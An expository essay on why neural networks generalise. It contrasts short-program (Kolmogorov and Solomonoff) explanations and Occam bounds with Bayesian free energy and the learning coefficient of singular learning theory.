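# Simple versus short: which complexity measure explains why neural networks generalise

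## What does it mean to call a trained network simple?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on examples such as photographs paired with the names of what they show. In the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, a computer takes a small random batch of examples, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, makes those changes, and repeats. A trained network is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also predicts well on examples that were not used in training.

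Many networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, so it is not obvious why they generalise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how easily networks can memorise. They trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones. One network was a reduced version of the image classifier Inception, with 1,649,402 parameters. Trained on the true labels without data augmentation or weight decay (two common aids against overfitting), it classified every training image and 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly. The same network, trained in the same way on random labels, again classified every training image correctly but only 9.78 per cent of the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

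A network that can fit arbitrary labels could presumably also fit the true labels on the training images and mislabel all other images. The generalisation puzzle is why training usually ends at weights that label new images correctly, when so many other weights would fit the training images equally well.

The older answer was based on the size of the whole class of functions that a network can express. Classical theorems guarantee that training error and test error stay close when that class is small enough, in a precise sense. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the random-label experiment undermines this answer because a class that can fit noise is not small in that sense. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experiment shows only that bounds computed from the architecture alone are usually too weak to be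 informative, not that deep networks cannot generalise.

Some researchers deny that there is much of a mystery. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because simple linear models can reproduce the same behaviour. But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this argument also relies on a bias towards simple solutions among those that fit the data. So both camps need to say what "simple" means. A common answer is that the shortest program that fits the data will generalise best. Isola (2024) gives this answer on a slide in *NN Generalization*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964 and adds that it is intractable but good to keep in mind.

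### Function, program and parameter

When sorting a list of numbers into increasing order, the *function* is the pairing of each possible list with its sorted version. A *program* is a procedure that produces this pairing. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and writes it down. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the sorted halves in order. Both give the same output on every list.

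Suppose a network carries out selection sort. Its *parameter*, written $w$, is the complete list of its $d$ weights. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, changes $w$ but not the computation. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. The same program therefore has infinitely many parameter settings in a given architecture.

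"Simple" can apply at any of these levels, and a network can be simple at one but not at another. Sorting is a simple function if some short program computes it, even if the program a particular network runs is convoluted. A program can be simple because it is short or because it is quick. Selection sort, for example, is easier to write down than merge sort but takes far more steps on a long list. For a parameter setting, the natural measure is how much precision it needs. Some settings stop working if a few weights change slightly, while others have many neighbours that work just as well.

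Something similar to the sorting example happens in trained networks. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct integers. Transformers are networks whose "attention" layers let each position in a sequence draw on the others. Each network had two attention layers, although one is enough for the task. All the networks they compared sorted perfectly at the training length, but removing the second attention layer either left accuracy perfect or reduced it to about zero. Some networks had learned a procedure that uses one attention layer, and others had learned a procedure that needs both. Which procedure a network learned depended on its random starting weights. When both layers started at the same scale, 26 per cent of 100 networks came to need both. Raising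 the second layer's starting scale from 0.01 to 0.013 increased that to 100 per cent.

However, these networks do not compute exactly the same function. The one-layer procedure fails on runs of consecutive integers, which are rare among random lists of 16, and on longer lists, where close neighbours become common. The two-layer procedure handles both. Gatmiry and colleagues call the one-layer procedure simpler, so in their sorting task the more complex solution generalised better to longer lists. In a companion task, finding the minimum of a list, the simpler solution did. They measure simplicity by the number of layers in use, not by program length or the precision of the weights. They also test on lists unlike the training lists, whereas the random-label puzzle concerns new examples of the same kind as the training examples. The experiment does not refute the claim that short programs generalise,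 but it shows that a claim about simplicity has little meaning unless it specifies the measure.

Murfet and Troiani (2025) observe in *Programs as Singularities* that statistical learning theory often treats a model as a function that assigns probabilities to data, and ignores the algorithm that computes it. They argue that Bayesian statistics can nevertheless distinguish between algorithms that make identical predictions.

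### The shortest program

The standard measure of a function's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Fix a universal machine $U$, that is, a computer that can run any program written in its own language. Then

$$C_U(f) = \min\{\, \text{length of } p \;:\; U(p, x) = f(x) \text{ for every input } x \,\},$$

with length counted in bits. Because the minimum runs over all programs for $f$, the number belongs to the function. Selection sort and merge sort do not get separate values; there is one value for sorting, and whichever program is shortest sets it. (*Description length* is the wider term: the number of bits needed to state something in an agreed code, which may be far from the shortest possible.)

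The definition depends on $U$, and the usual defence is that it does not depend on it much. If $V$ is another universal machine, someone can write an interpreter that runs $U$'s programs on $V$, and putting the interpreter in front of any program for $U$ turns it into a program for $V$. The same works in reverse. So there is a constant $c$, fixed by the two machines and independent of $f$, with

$$|C_U(f) - C_V(f)| \le c \quad \text{for every } f.$$

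This guarantees that if $g$ is more complex than $f$ by more than $2c$ bits on one machine, it is also more complex on the other. There is no such guarantee for smaller differences. Suppose that $c$ is 1,000 bits, and that $f$ and $g$ have complexities of 500 and 900 bits on the first machine. The second machine may rank them the other way round, and the two rankings are equally legitimate. A universal machine can even have merge sort as a built-in instruction, so that sorting has a complexity of only a few bits.

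Sterkenburg and colleagues make this objection to description length in general. A hypothesis that is short in one encoding can always be made long in another, so which individual models count as simple depends on the encoding. Counting parameters does not avoid the problem, because a parametrisation is also an encoding. The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has a single parameter, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which it can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling. Explaining a particular network's generalisation by its "low Kolmogorov complexity" is therefore a definite claim only once the machine is fixed, or when the differences in complexity are much larger than the constant. The alternative that Murfet and Troiani study still involves a choice of this kind, because the geometry they attach to a program also depends on which universal machine runs it.

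### Probabilities over parameters

A *statistical model* is a family of probability distributions, one for each parameter:

$$p(y \mid x, w).$$

For a sorting network, $x$ is a list, $y$ is a candidate output, and $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to that output. Bayesian statistics adds a *prior*, a distribution over parameters that expresses what one believes before seeing data:

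$$\varphi(w) \ge 0, \qquad \int \varphi(w)\,dw = 1.$$

After $n$ examples, collected in a dataset $D_n$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*,

$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,\varphi(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

where $Z_n$ is the number that makes the total probability equal to one. Parameters that gave high probability to the observed outputs gain; the rest lose.

To say how good a parameter really is, as opposed to how well it did on $n$ examples, one compares its predictions with the true distribution $q$. The comparison used here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

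$$K(w) = \sum_x q(x) \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x, w)}.$$

$K(w)$ is zero when the network's predictions match the truth on every input that can occur, and positive otherwise. Every parameter setting that sorts perfectly has $K(w) = 0$, whether it runs selection sort or merge sort.

For two such settings, $w_1$ and $w_2$, every factor in the product is the same, so the ratio of their posterior densities stays at its prior value, $\varphi(w_1)/\varphi(w_2)$, however much data there is. But data can change the relative probability of the regions around them. The posterior probability of "something close to this selection-sort network" is an integral over a neighbourhood, and it depends on how many of the neighbours also predict well. The way a network implements a function can therefore affect a calculation that seems to depend only on predictions.

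### Regular and singular models

In textbook statistics, the neighbourhoods all look alike. For example, if we fit a line $y = wx$ to data with true slope $w_0$ and noise of variance one, then $K(w) = \tfrac12 (w - w_0)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over inputs. This is a parabola with a single minimum at $w_0$. A model is *regular* if different parameters always give different distributions and every infinitesimal change of parameter changes the distribution at leading order. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix, which measures this sensitivity, is invertible. A model that fails either condition is *singular*.

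Neural networks break both. Consider a single ReLU neuron with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$, so that it contributes $a\max(0, bx)$ to the output, and suppose that the right contribution is zero. With noise of variance one and inputs spread symmetrically around zero,

$$K(a, b) = \tfrac14\, a^2 b^2\, \mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

If $b = 0$, the neuron outputs zero on every input, so $a$ can take any value without changing the prediction. If $a = 0$, the neuron's output never reaches the prediction, so $b$ can take any value. The perfect settings therefore form a cross in the plane instead of a single point. At the centre of the cross, either weight can move alone without changing $K$, and if both move by a small amount $t$, $K$ rises only like $t^4$, compared with $t^2$ in the straight-line model. *Degeneracy* refers both to directions in which nothing changes and to directions in which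 the loss rises unusually slowly. It also occurs when two neurons have identical incoming weights, because only the sum $a_1 + a_2$ of their outgoing weights matters, so one can grow while the other shrinks by the same amount.

The doubling-and-halving symmetry is a form of degeneracy that every ReLU network has at every setting of its weights, so it cannot by itself distinguish one solution from another. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a May 2024 podcast episode, Murfet acknowledged this to Filan, but said that different kinds of solution have different kinds and amounts of degeneracy, and that Bayesian learning trades degeneracy off against accuracy. In the sorting experiment, the unused second attention layer of a one-layer solution would be a natural place to look for free directions, though accuracy that survives the layer's removal is weaker evidence for them than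 completely unchanged predictions would be.

### Murfet's claim

*Simple versus Short*, which Murfet published on the forum LessWrong in March 2024, claims that in singular models Bayesian model selection penalises the learning coefficient, a quantity that reflects how precisely the parameters must be set. Murfet argued that we should not assume this is a description length without a proof connecting the two. His example was a universal machine that sometimes misreads instructions. If two programs are equally long and equally accurate, the one less affected by misreadings can receive more posterior probability. The claim concerns Bayesian learning, and Murfet wrote that its relation to the training of neural networks was not understood.

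*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) had already used the machine in the example. It placed the ordinary codes of a universal machine inside a continuous space of probability distributions over codes, which makes it possible to ask about a program's neighbourhood. The 2024 post added the link between error correction and the learning coefficient, and a warning to people who reason about neural networks in terms of short programs.

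One reader objected that Bayesian statistics with typical models is already well known to favour short descriptions, and that neural networks only call for some caveats. A reply defending the post argued that the link between short descriptions and high posterior probability has been established only for regular models, and that it is odd to call these typical in a discussion of machine learning. The reply also conceded that a misreading universal machine is not a typical model either, and that it was unclear how far the observation generalises. The example shows that intuitions from regular models can fail in a singular one, but not which solutions a real network will favour.

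"Learning" also has two senses. Bayesians mean that a whole distribution over parameters shifts as $n$ grows, while engineers mean that a single parameter setting moves downhill from a random start. Murfet told Filan that carrying predictions from the Bayesian process over to gradient training had not yet been rigorously justified, and he treated such predictions as something to test by experiment.

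## Why would short programs generalise, and is it their shortness that does the work?

Two classical arguments support the idea that a short program which fits the data will also do well on new data. One, from Solomonoff, concerns a learner with unlimited computing power that predicts a sequence one symbol at a time. The other is an elementary counting argument about rules that label independent examples, as an image classifier does. Both are mathematically sound, but there is a dispute over whether they work because the programs are short.

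### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose that a universal machine reads its program from a stream of coin flips. A particular program of $L$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves its chance. Solomonoff took these chances as a prior. The probability that the machine's output begins with the symbols $x$ is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits and no program in the sum is an extension of another. To predict the next symbol, the learner conditions on what it has seen: the probability of $b$ after $x$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$. Programs that would have printed something else drop out, and short programs carry most of the weight among those that remain.

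Suppose now that some program of $L$ bits prints the whole sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that the learner is going to see. That program never drops out, so $M(x_1 \dots x_t) \ge 2^{-L}$ however large $t$ becomes. But $M(x_1 \dots x_t)$ is also the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to the correct symbols, one after another. Taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} -\ln M(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}) \le L \ln 2.$$

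If the symbols are zeros and ones and the learner always predicts the likelier one, it errs only when it gave the correct symbol a probability of one half or less. Each error accounts for at least $\ln 2$ of the total, so the learner makes at most $L$ errors on an infinite sequence. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise gives a number of errors on the order of the sequence's complexity. For sequences generated by a computable random process $\mu$, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly shows that the expected squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones add up to less than $C(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant.

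This result is strong because it assumes almost nothing about the source except that a computer could simulate it, so the symbols can depend on one another in any computable way. The drawback is that no computer can evaluate $M$ exactly.

### The Occam bound

The counting argument requires independent examples but no universal machine. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives the standard proof. The list $H$ of candidate rules is finite and fixed before seeing any data, and a rule is bad if its true error rate is above $\varepsilon$. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it labels all $n$ independent examples correctly with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that at least one bad rule on the list labels all $n$ correctly is at most the sum of the individual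 chances (the "union bound"), which is at most $|H|\,e^{-\varepsilon n}$.

Let the candidates be all programs of at most $L$ bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. There are at most $2^L$ of them. Setting $2^L e^{-\varepsilon n}$ equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every program of at most $L$ bits that fits all $n$ examples has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. For a program of 1,000 bits, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ is $(693.1 + 4.6)/10{,}000$, or about 7 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the program's length. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a million would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to it.

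A learner does not need to choose $L$ in advance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state a version in which each rule $f$ has its own description length $\ell(f)$. The lengths can take any values that satisfy the Kraft inequality, $\sum_f 2^{-\ell(f)} \le 1$. If each rule gets a share $2^{-\ell(f)}$ of the permitted failure probability $\delta$, the same proof works with $\ell(f)$ in place of $L$. The shortest rule that fits the data cannot be longer than the true rule, because the true rule also fits. So a learner that picks the shortest fitting rule needs a number of examples proportional to the length of the true rule.

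The bound is useless for neural networks with the obvious code, which writes out every weight. At 32 bits each, the weights of the reduced Inception network from the random-label experiment take about 53 million bits. Even with all 60,000 CIFAR10 images as training examples, the formula would give an upper bound of 610 on the error rate, which can never exceed 1. Explaining the network's success this way requires showing that it has a far shorter description.

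### Few candidates or short ones?

The proof uses the length $L$ only once, to count the candidates. In a note called *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that length affects the guarantee only through this count. In his view, the theorem is valid but does not explain why simplicity matters. The guarantee holds for short rules because "simple rules are scarce in the space of all possible rules", and it would hold for any other equally small set of rules.

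His example uses deliberately complicated rules. He numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$ for a prime $m$ no larger than $n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, this leaves 1,229 rules. If one of them fits all 10,000 examples, the union bound with $\delta = 0.01$ gives an error rate of at most 0.12 per cent, about a sixtieth of the bound for the 1,000-bit programs. Yet if programs are numbered from shortest to longest, the rule for $m = 7$ has over two million bits, and the rule for $m = 11$ has nearly a trillion.

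The *functions* on Shalizi's list have low Kolmogorov complexity, even though the listed programs are huge. A short program containing only $m$ (at most 14 bits) and some fixed instructions can compute $m^{m^m}$ and then run the listed program with that number. We can avoid this problem by using random functions instead. A yes-or-no rule for 20-bit inputs is a table with about a million entries. If we draw $2^{1000}$ such tables at random before seeing the data, almost all of them will have no description much shorter than a million bits. If one of these fits 10,000 examples, its guarantee is again 7 per cent.

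None of the $2^{1000}$ random tables is likely to fit. A random table agrees with the true labels of 10,000 different inputs with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, so the chance that any of the tables does so is at most $2^{-9{,}000}$. I think the crux is that the bound makes it unlikely that a rule from a small list will fit the data and still generalise badly, but gives no reason to expect that any rule on the list will fit.

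The list must also be independent of the data. Suppose someone looks at the 10,000 examples, writes a lookup table that reproduces them, and only then declares a list containing just that table. Putting $|H| = 1$ into the formula would give an error rate below 0.05 per cent, although the table may be wrong on every other input. Someone would make the same mistake with description length if they designed the code after seeing which network training produced.

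Goldberg and colleagues also describe a guarantee that doesn't require the rule to have a short description. Suppose the true rule labels points "yes" if they fall inside a certain rectangle in the plane, with sides parallel to the axes. The learner keeps only the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest "yes" points and predicts "yes" inside the smallest rectangle that contains them. The coordinates may have infinitely many digits. The guarantee holds because at most four of the $n$ examples determine the learner's rectangle, and there are limited ways to choose four. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, their bound on the error rate is about 0.4 per cent.

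Solomonoff's error bound similarly comes from the weight $2^{-L}$ of the true program. A Bayesian learner who gives the true sequence any other prior weight $w$ gets the same bound with $\ln(1/w)$ in place of $L \ln 2$. Because the weights cannot add up to more than one, only a few hypotheses can have large weights, and shortness is one way to choose them.

### A default, but in which language?

Someone still has to choose the list or the weights, and short programs are a reasonable default. If the regularities we want a learner to find have short programs, a short-program prior will favour them over random tables, which do not.

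There is also a more general defence, which does not assume that the truth is short. Take any rival weighting $w$ that a computer can calculate. Then there is a constant $c_w$, roughly the length of a program that calculates $w$, such that

$$C(f) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w(f)} + c_w \quad \text{for every } f.$$

This is one form of the *coding theorem*, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) extends from strings to functions. A learner that uses program length therefore needs at most $c_w$ more bits than someone who guessed the better weighting $w$ from the start. For example, a short-program prior already covers the baroque list with only a few extra bits. The random tables would need far more, because a program that lists them would be astronomically long.

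This defence is weak if the constants are large compared with the data. On another universal machine, the 1,000-bit program might need 2,000 bits. With 10,000 examples, the bound on its error would then rise from 7 to 14 per cent. With a million examples, it would rise from 0.07 to 0.14 per cent, which hardly matters. The effect of the choice of machine becomes negligible as data accumulate, but the theory does not limit how many examples that takes.

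Shalizi accepts description length as a reasonable measure of simplicity but notes that it depends on the language. Yang, Li and colleagues' definition makes this explicit, because it counts any assignment of lengths that satisfies the Kraft inequality as a description language. Someone could design a language in which each of the 1,229 baroque rules takes 11 bits. The claim that the world's regularities are short is therefore an empirical one about how well the world fits a particular language. It may well be true of ordinary programming languages, but people designed those to express regularities they already knew about.

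Changing the language can also change which rule a learner chooses. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that if every rule is at most, say, three times as long in a second language as in the first, the length term in the bound at most triples. But the shortest rule that fits the training data may differ between the languages, and the two rules may disagree on inputs that the training distribution never produces.

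Yang, Li and colleagues compared two ways of training a language model on calculations with many nested steps. In one, the model sees every step written so far, while in the other it solves each subproblem in a separate context and passes back only the answer. With enough data, the model that saw every step matched the restricted model on calculations like those in training, but its accuracy collapsed on modestly longer ones, where the restricted model stayed accurate. They attribute the failure to shortcuts. For instance, an inner step may leave a value in view that happens to equal the final answer throughout training, and copying that value is a shorter rule than doing the calculation. The Occam bound still holds for the shortcut on the training distribution, so a preference for short programs does not prevent this failure.

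### A theorem about networks that run simple programs

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) prove that the counting argument can apply to actual neural networks when the data come from a short program. They define a small language of "simple neural programs", which resembles a restricted Python. Its variables hold non-negative integers or true-or-false values. A program can assign values, add, subtract, compare, multiply by a constant, choose between two values with an "if", and repeat a block with a "for" loop, but it cannot use arrays, "while" loops or recursion.

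Each such program translates into a network of ReLUs. Every variable becomes a neuron, and most statements become one or two layers. To test whether an integer $x$ is zero, for example, the network can compute

$$\sigma(x+1) + \sigma(x-1) - 2\sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \max(0, x),$$

which is 1 when $x = 0$ and 0 for every other integer. A loop becomes many identical copies of the same block of layers, with a switch that makes the surplus copies do nothing.

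Chatterjee and Sudijono then define the description length of a network as the smallest number of symbols that specifies all its weights. Their alphabet includes binary digits and, importantly, a sign for "repeat this part so many times". Suppose a program has $k$ statements and $V$ variables, and none of its values exceeds $B$. Its network has on the order of $k$ distinct layers, each with a weight matrix of at most on the order of $k^2V^2$ entries. Each entry takes about $\log_2 B$ digits, so the description length is at most on the order of $k^3V^2\log_2 B$.

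The rest of the proof is an Occam argument. The number of networks with descriptions of at most $s$ symbols grows at most exponentially in $s$. The shortest network that fits the data is no longer than the translated program, so both belong to the same limited set, and two members of that set that differ on many inputs are unlikely to agree on all the examples. For the shortest fitting network $\hat f$ and a new input $x$, the result is

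$$\Pr\big(\hat f(x) \text{ is wrong}\big) \le \frac{a\,k^3V^2 \ln B}{n},$$

where $a$ is a constant that does not depend on the program or the data.

One example is recognising prime numbers between 1 and $N$. The program has 11 statements and 9 variables, and $B = N^2$, so the error falls like $\ln N / n$. However, the factors this rate leaves out are large. Always answering "not prime" is wrong only about 5 per cent of the time when $N$ is one billion, and even if $a$ were 1, it would take nearly 90 million examples to bring the bound below that error rate. The result is strong because the number of examples required grows slowly with $N$. For numbers of up to 100 digits, about 11 billion examples would be enough, which is a tiny fraction of the range.

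The choice of language matters too. To implement its loops, the prime-checking network uses more than $N^2$ copies of some blocks. Without the sign for repetition, its description would be longer than a list of all the answers up to $N$, and the argument would give no useful guarantee. The code suits these networks because Chatterjee and Sudijono designed it for programs with loops. That is legitimate, since they fixed the code without looking at the data, but "short" here means short in a code that can describe repetition briefly.

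The main theorem also assumes that every label is exactly what the program outputs. If some labels are wrong, a network that fits all the data has to memorise them, and each wrong label lengthens the network's description. In the extension to noisy data, when a fraction $\rho$ of the labels for primes is corrupted, the bound on the error levels off at about $\rho$ plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\rho \ln N}$, however many examples there are. With entirely random labels, the description grows as fast as the data and the guarantee disappears. An advantage of description length over the capacity of the architecture is that it can distinguish a network that has found a rule from one of the same architecture that has memorised noise.

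None of this applies directly to trained networks. The theorem concerns the shortest network among all architectures, whereas training adjusts the weights of a single architecture. Chatterjee and Sudijono say that the theorem offers no way to find the shortest network except brute-force search and does not cover gradient-based training. They mention experiments in which networks tend towards low-complexity functions, and suggest that proving this for gradient-based training could lead to practical bounds.

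### What a learner can find in limited time

Brute-force search is hard to avoid in general. Goldberg and colleagues explain that, if secure one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can decide whether some program of at most $s$ bits prints a given string within $t$ steps. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography depends on them. Learning seems to require even more, since a learner has to produce a good rule and not merely confirm that one exists.

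Cryptography also provides examples of data with short programs that are of no use to a realistic learner. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The seed and the generator together form a short, fast program for the string. Solomonoff's learner would make at most about as many errors as that program has bits. A learner with realistic computing power would do no better than guessing, so it would make about half a million errors.

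Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a measure of complexity around this gap. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit and assign probabilities to the data $X$, they take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

which is a two-part code, one part for the model and one for the data given the model. They call the length of the winning program the *epiplexity* of the data, and the second term the time-bounded entropy. For the output of a pseudorandom generator, they prove that the epiplexity is close to a small constant and the entropy is nearly as large as the string is long. In other words, to a learner with limited time the string is noise with no structure to learn. If this is right, the existence of a short program for the data cannot by itself explain why training succeeds. The regularity must also be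 one that the learner can find.

Some researchers have tried to recover Solomonoff's method under a time limit. Goldberg and colleagues report a theorem that an efficient learner could imitate this method if an efficient algorithm could estimate time-bounded complexity, but that premise conflicts with standard cryptographic assumptions. The method in *Learning with Simulators* (2026) needs only approximate samples from a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's prior, not its exact probabilities. A time limit also weakens the defence against dependence on the language. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* notes that complexity with limits on time and memory lacks the universal properties of the unlimited kind. One reason is that an interpreter takes time to run, so a program that meets the limit on one machine may exceed it on another.

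A more practical approach is to look for a short code for a network that has already been trained. *Requential Coding* (2026) encodes a network through data that the network generates during training, with a stronger model selecting which samples to use. It reports much shorter codes than earlier methods and state-of-the-art generalisation bounds for large networks. A network can have a short code even if its weights are long when written out, as long as the process that leads to them can be described briefly.

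Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use a simpler code. They split the training labels into blocks and encode each block with the predictions of a network trained on the earlier blocks. They then take the total code length and subtract the length needed to encode all the labels with the final network. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, the difference also had correlations above 0.9 with the generalisation error. This result supports shortness less than it seems to, because each block is new to the network that encodes it, so the total code length already measures how well the network generalised at each stage of training.

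## What does Bayesian model selection penalise, if not length?

Solomonoff's learner favours short programs because its prior assigns them higher probability. The prior of a Bayesian neural network is usually a smooth distribution over weights, such as a bell curve around zero, and does not depend on program length. If Bayesian learning still favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, the reason must be how much of the parameter space each solution occupies.

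The quantity to look at is $Z_n$, the number that normalises the posterior. In terms of the average log loss $L_n$ on the training examples ($L$ no longer means program length), it is

$$Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw, \qquad L_n(w) = -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The marginal likelihood $Z_n$ is the probability of the observed outputs when the weights are drawn from the prior. Its negative logarithm, $F_n = -\log Z_n$, is called the *free energy*. If two models start out equally probable, the odds after $n$ examples in favour of the one with lower free energy are $e$ to the power of the difference in their free energies. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A difference of one nat means odds of 2.7 to 1, and ten nats mean odds of 22,000 to 1.

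Free energy is also a running total of prediction losses, because

$$F_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{i-1}),$$

where each prediction averages over the posterior from the earlier examples. Solomonoff's error bound limits the same kind of total. A model has low free energy if it would have predicted each output well from the ones before it.

### The penalty in a regular model

In a regular model we can approximate the integral by a Gaussian one, a method that goes back to Laplace. Let $\hat w$ be the parameter with the lowest training loss. The slope of the loss is zero there, so the first term that matters nearby is quadratic:

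$$nL_n(w) \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac n2 (w-\hat w)^{\top} J\,(w - \hat w).$$

Here $J$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along the eigenvectors of $J$, with curvatures $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_d$, the integral splits into $d$ separate factors,

$$\int e^{-n\mu_j v^2/2}\,dv = \sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n\mu_j}}.$$

Multiplying them together and taking minus the logarithm gives

$$F_n \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac d2 \log n + \left[\tfrac12 \log\det J - \tfrac d2 \log 2\pi - \log\varphi(\hat w)\right].$$

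Every factor shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, because more data confine each parameter to a narrower range. Each parameter therefore adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$, or 4.6 nats at $n = 10{,}000$. The terms in the bracket do not grow with $n$, and dropping them leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978.

The Gaussian step requires every curvature $\mu_j$ to be positive, so that $J$ is invertible. If some $\mu_j$ is zero, its factor is infinite and so is the estimate of $Z_n$. The true integral stays finite, since the prior has a total probability of one. The estimate fails because a bell curve no longer resembles the integrand. For the single ReLU neuron with $K(a,b) = \tfrac14 a^2b^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, the Hessian of $K$ has a zero eigenvalue everywhere on the cross of perfect settings and is the zero matrix at the centre. Adding a small number to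 the zero curvatures would make the formula finite, but the answer would depend on that number, and the formula would still add a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ for a parameter that has no effect.

BIC gives an absurd result for the reduced Inception network from the random-label experiment. With 1,649,402 parameters and CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, its penalty is about 8.9 million nats. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes has a negative log-likelihood of only $50{,}000 \times \log 10$, or about 115,000 nats. BIC would therefore rank even a network that labelled every image perfectly far below guessing. BIC's derivation assumes many more examples than parameters, so it would be unreliable here even if the network were regular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, explains that BIC does not in general approximate the free energy of a singular model.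 *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) adds that the Akaike information criterion, another standard penalty on the number of parameters, is not valid for such models either.

### From curvature to volume

The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe solved the problem by measuring volume instead of curvature. The resulting theory is known as singular learning theory. Let $w_0$ be an optimal parameter, and suppose for now that it predicts perfectly, so that $K(w_0) = 0$. If we ignore sampling noise, then

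$$Z_n \approx e^{-nL_n(w_0)} \int \varphi(w)\, e^{-nK(w)}\,dw.$$

The factor $e^{-nK(w)}$ is close to one where $K(w)$ is much smaller than $1/n$ and close to zero where it is much larger. The integral is therefore roughly the prior probability of the region where $K(w) < 1/n$. To make this exact, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability that $K(w) < \varepsilon$. Integration by parts then gives

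$$\int \varphi(w)\, e^{-nK(w)}\,dw = \int_0^\infty e^{-s}\, V(s/n)\,ds,$$

so the growth of the penalty depends entirely on how quickly $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

In a regular model, the region where $K(w) < \varepsilon$ is close to an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. The general law, which Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives for both kinds of model, is

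$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, a positive rational number which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number $m$ is its *multiplicity*, which lies between 1 and $d$. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerated divergence divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. A smooth $K$ cannot rise faster than quadratically from a minimum inside the parameter space, so if the prior is positive there, $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$.

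Putting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ into minus the logarithm of the volume gives the terms in Watanabe's expansion of the free energy:

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + R_n,$$

where $R_n$ is a random term whose distribution settles down as $n$ grows. Sampling noise does not affect the terms before it. The difference between the training losses at $w$ and $w_0$ deviates from $K(w)$ by a random amount of order $\sqrt{K(w)/n}$. In the region that matters, $K(w)$ is about $1/n$, so the deviation is also about $1/n$. Multiplied by $n$, it changes the free energy by an amount of order one, which belongs in $R_n$.

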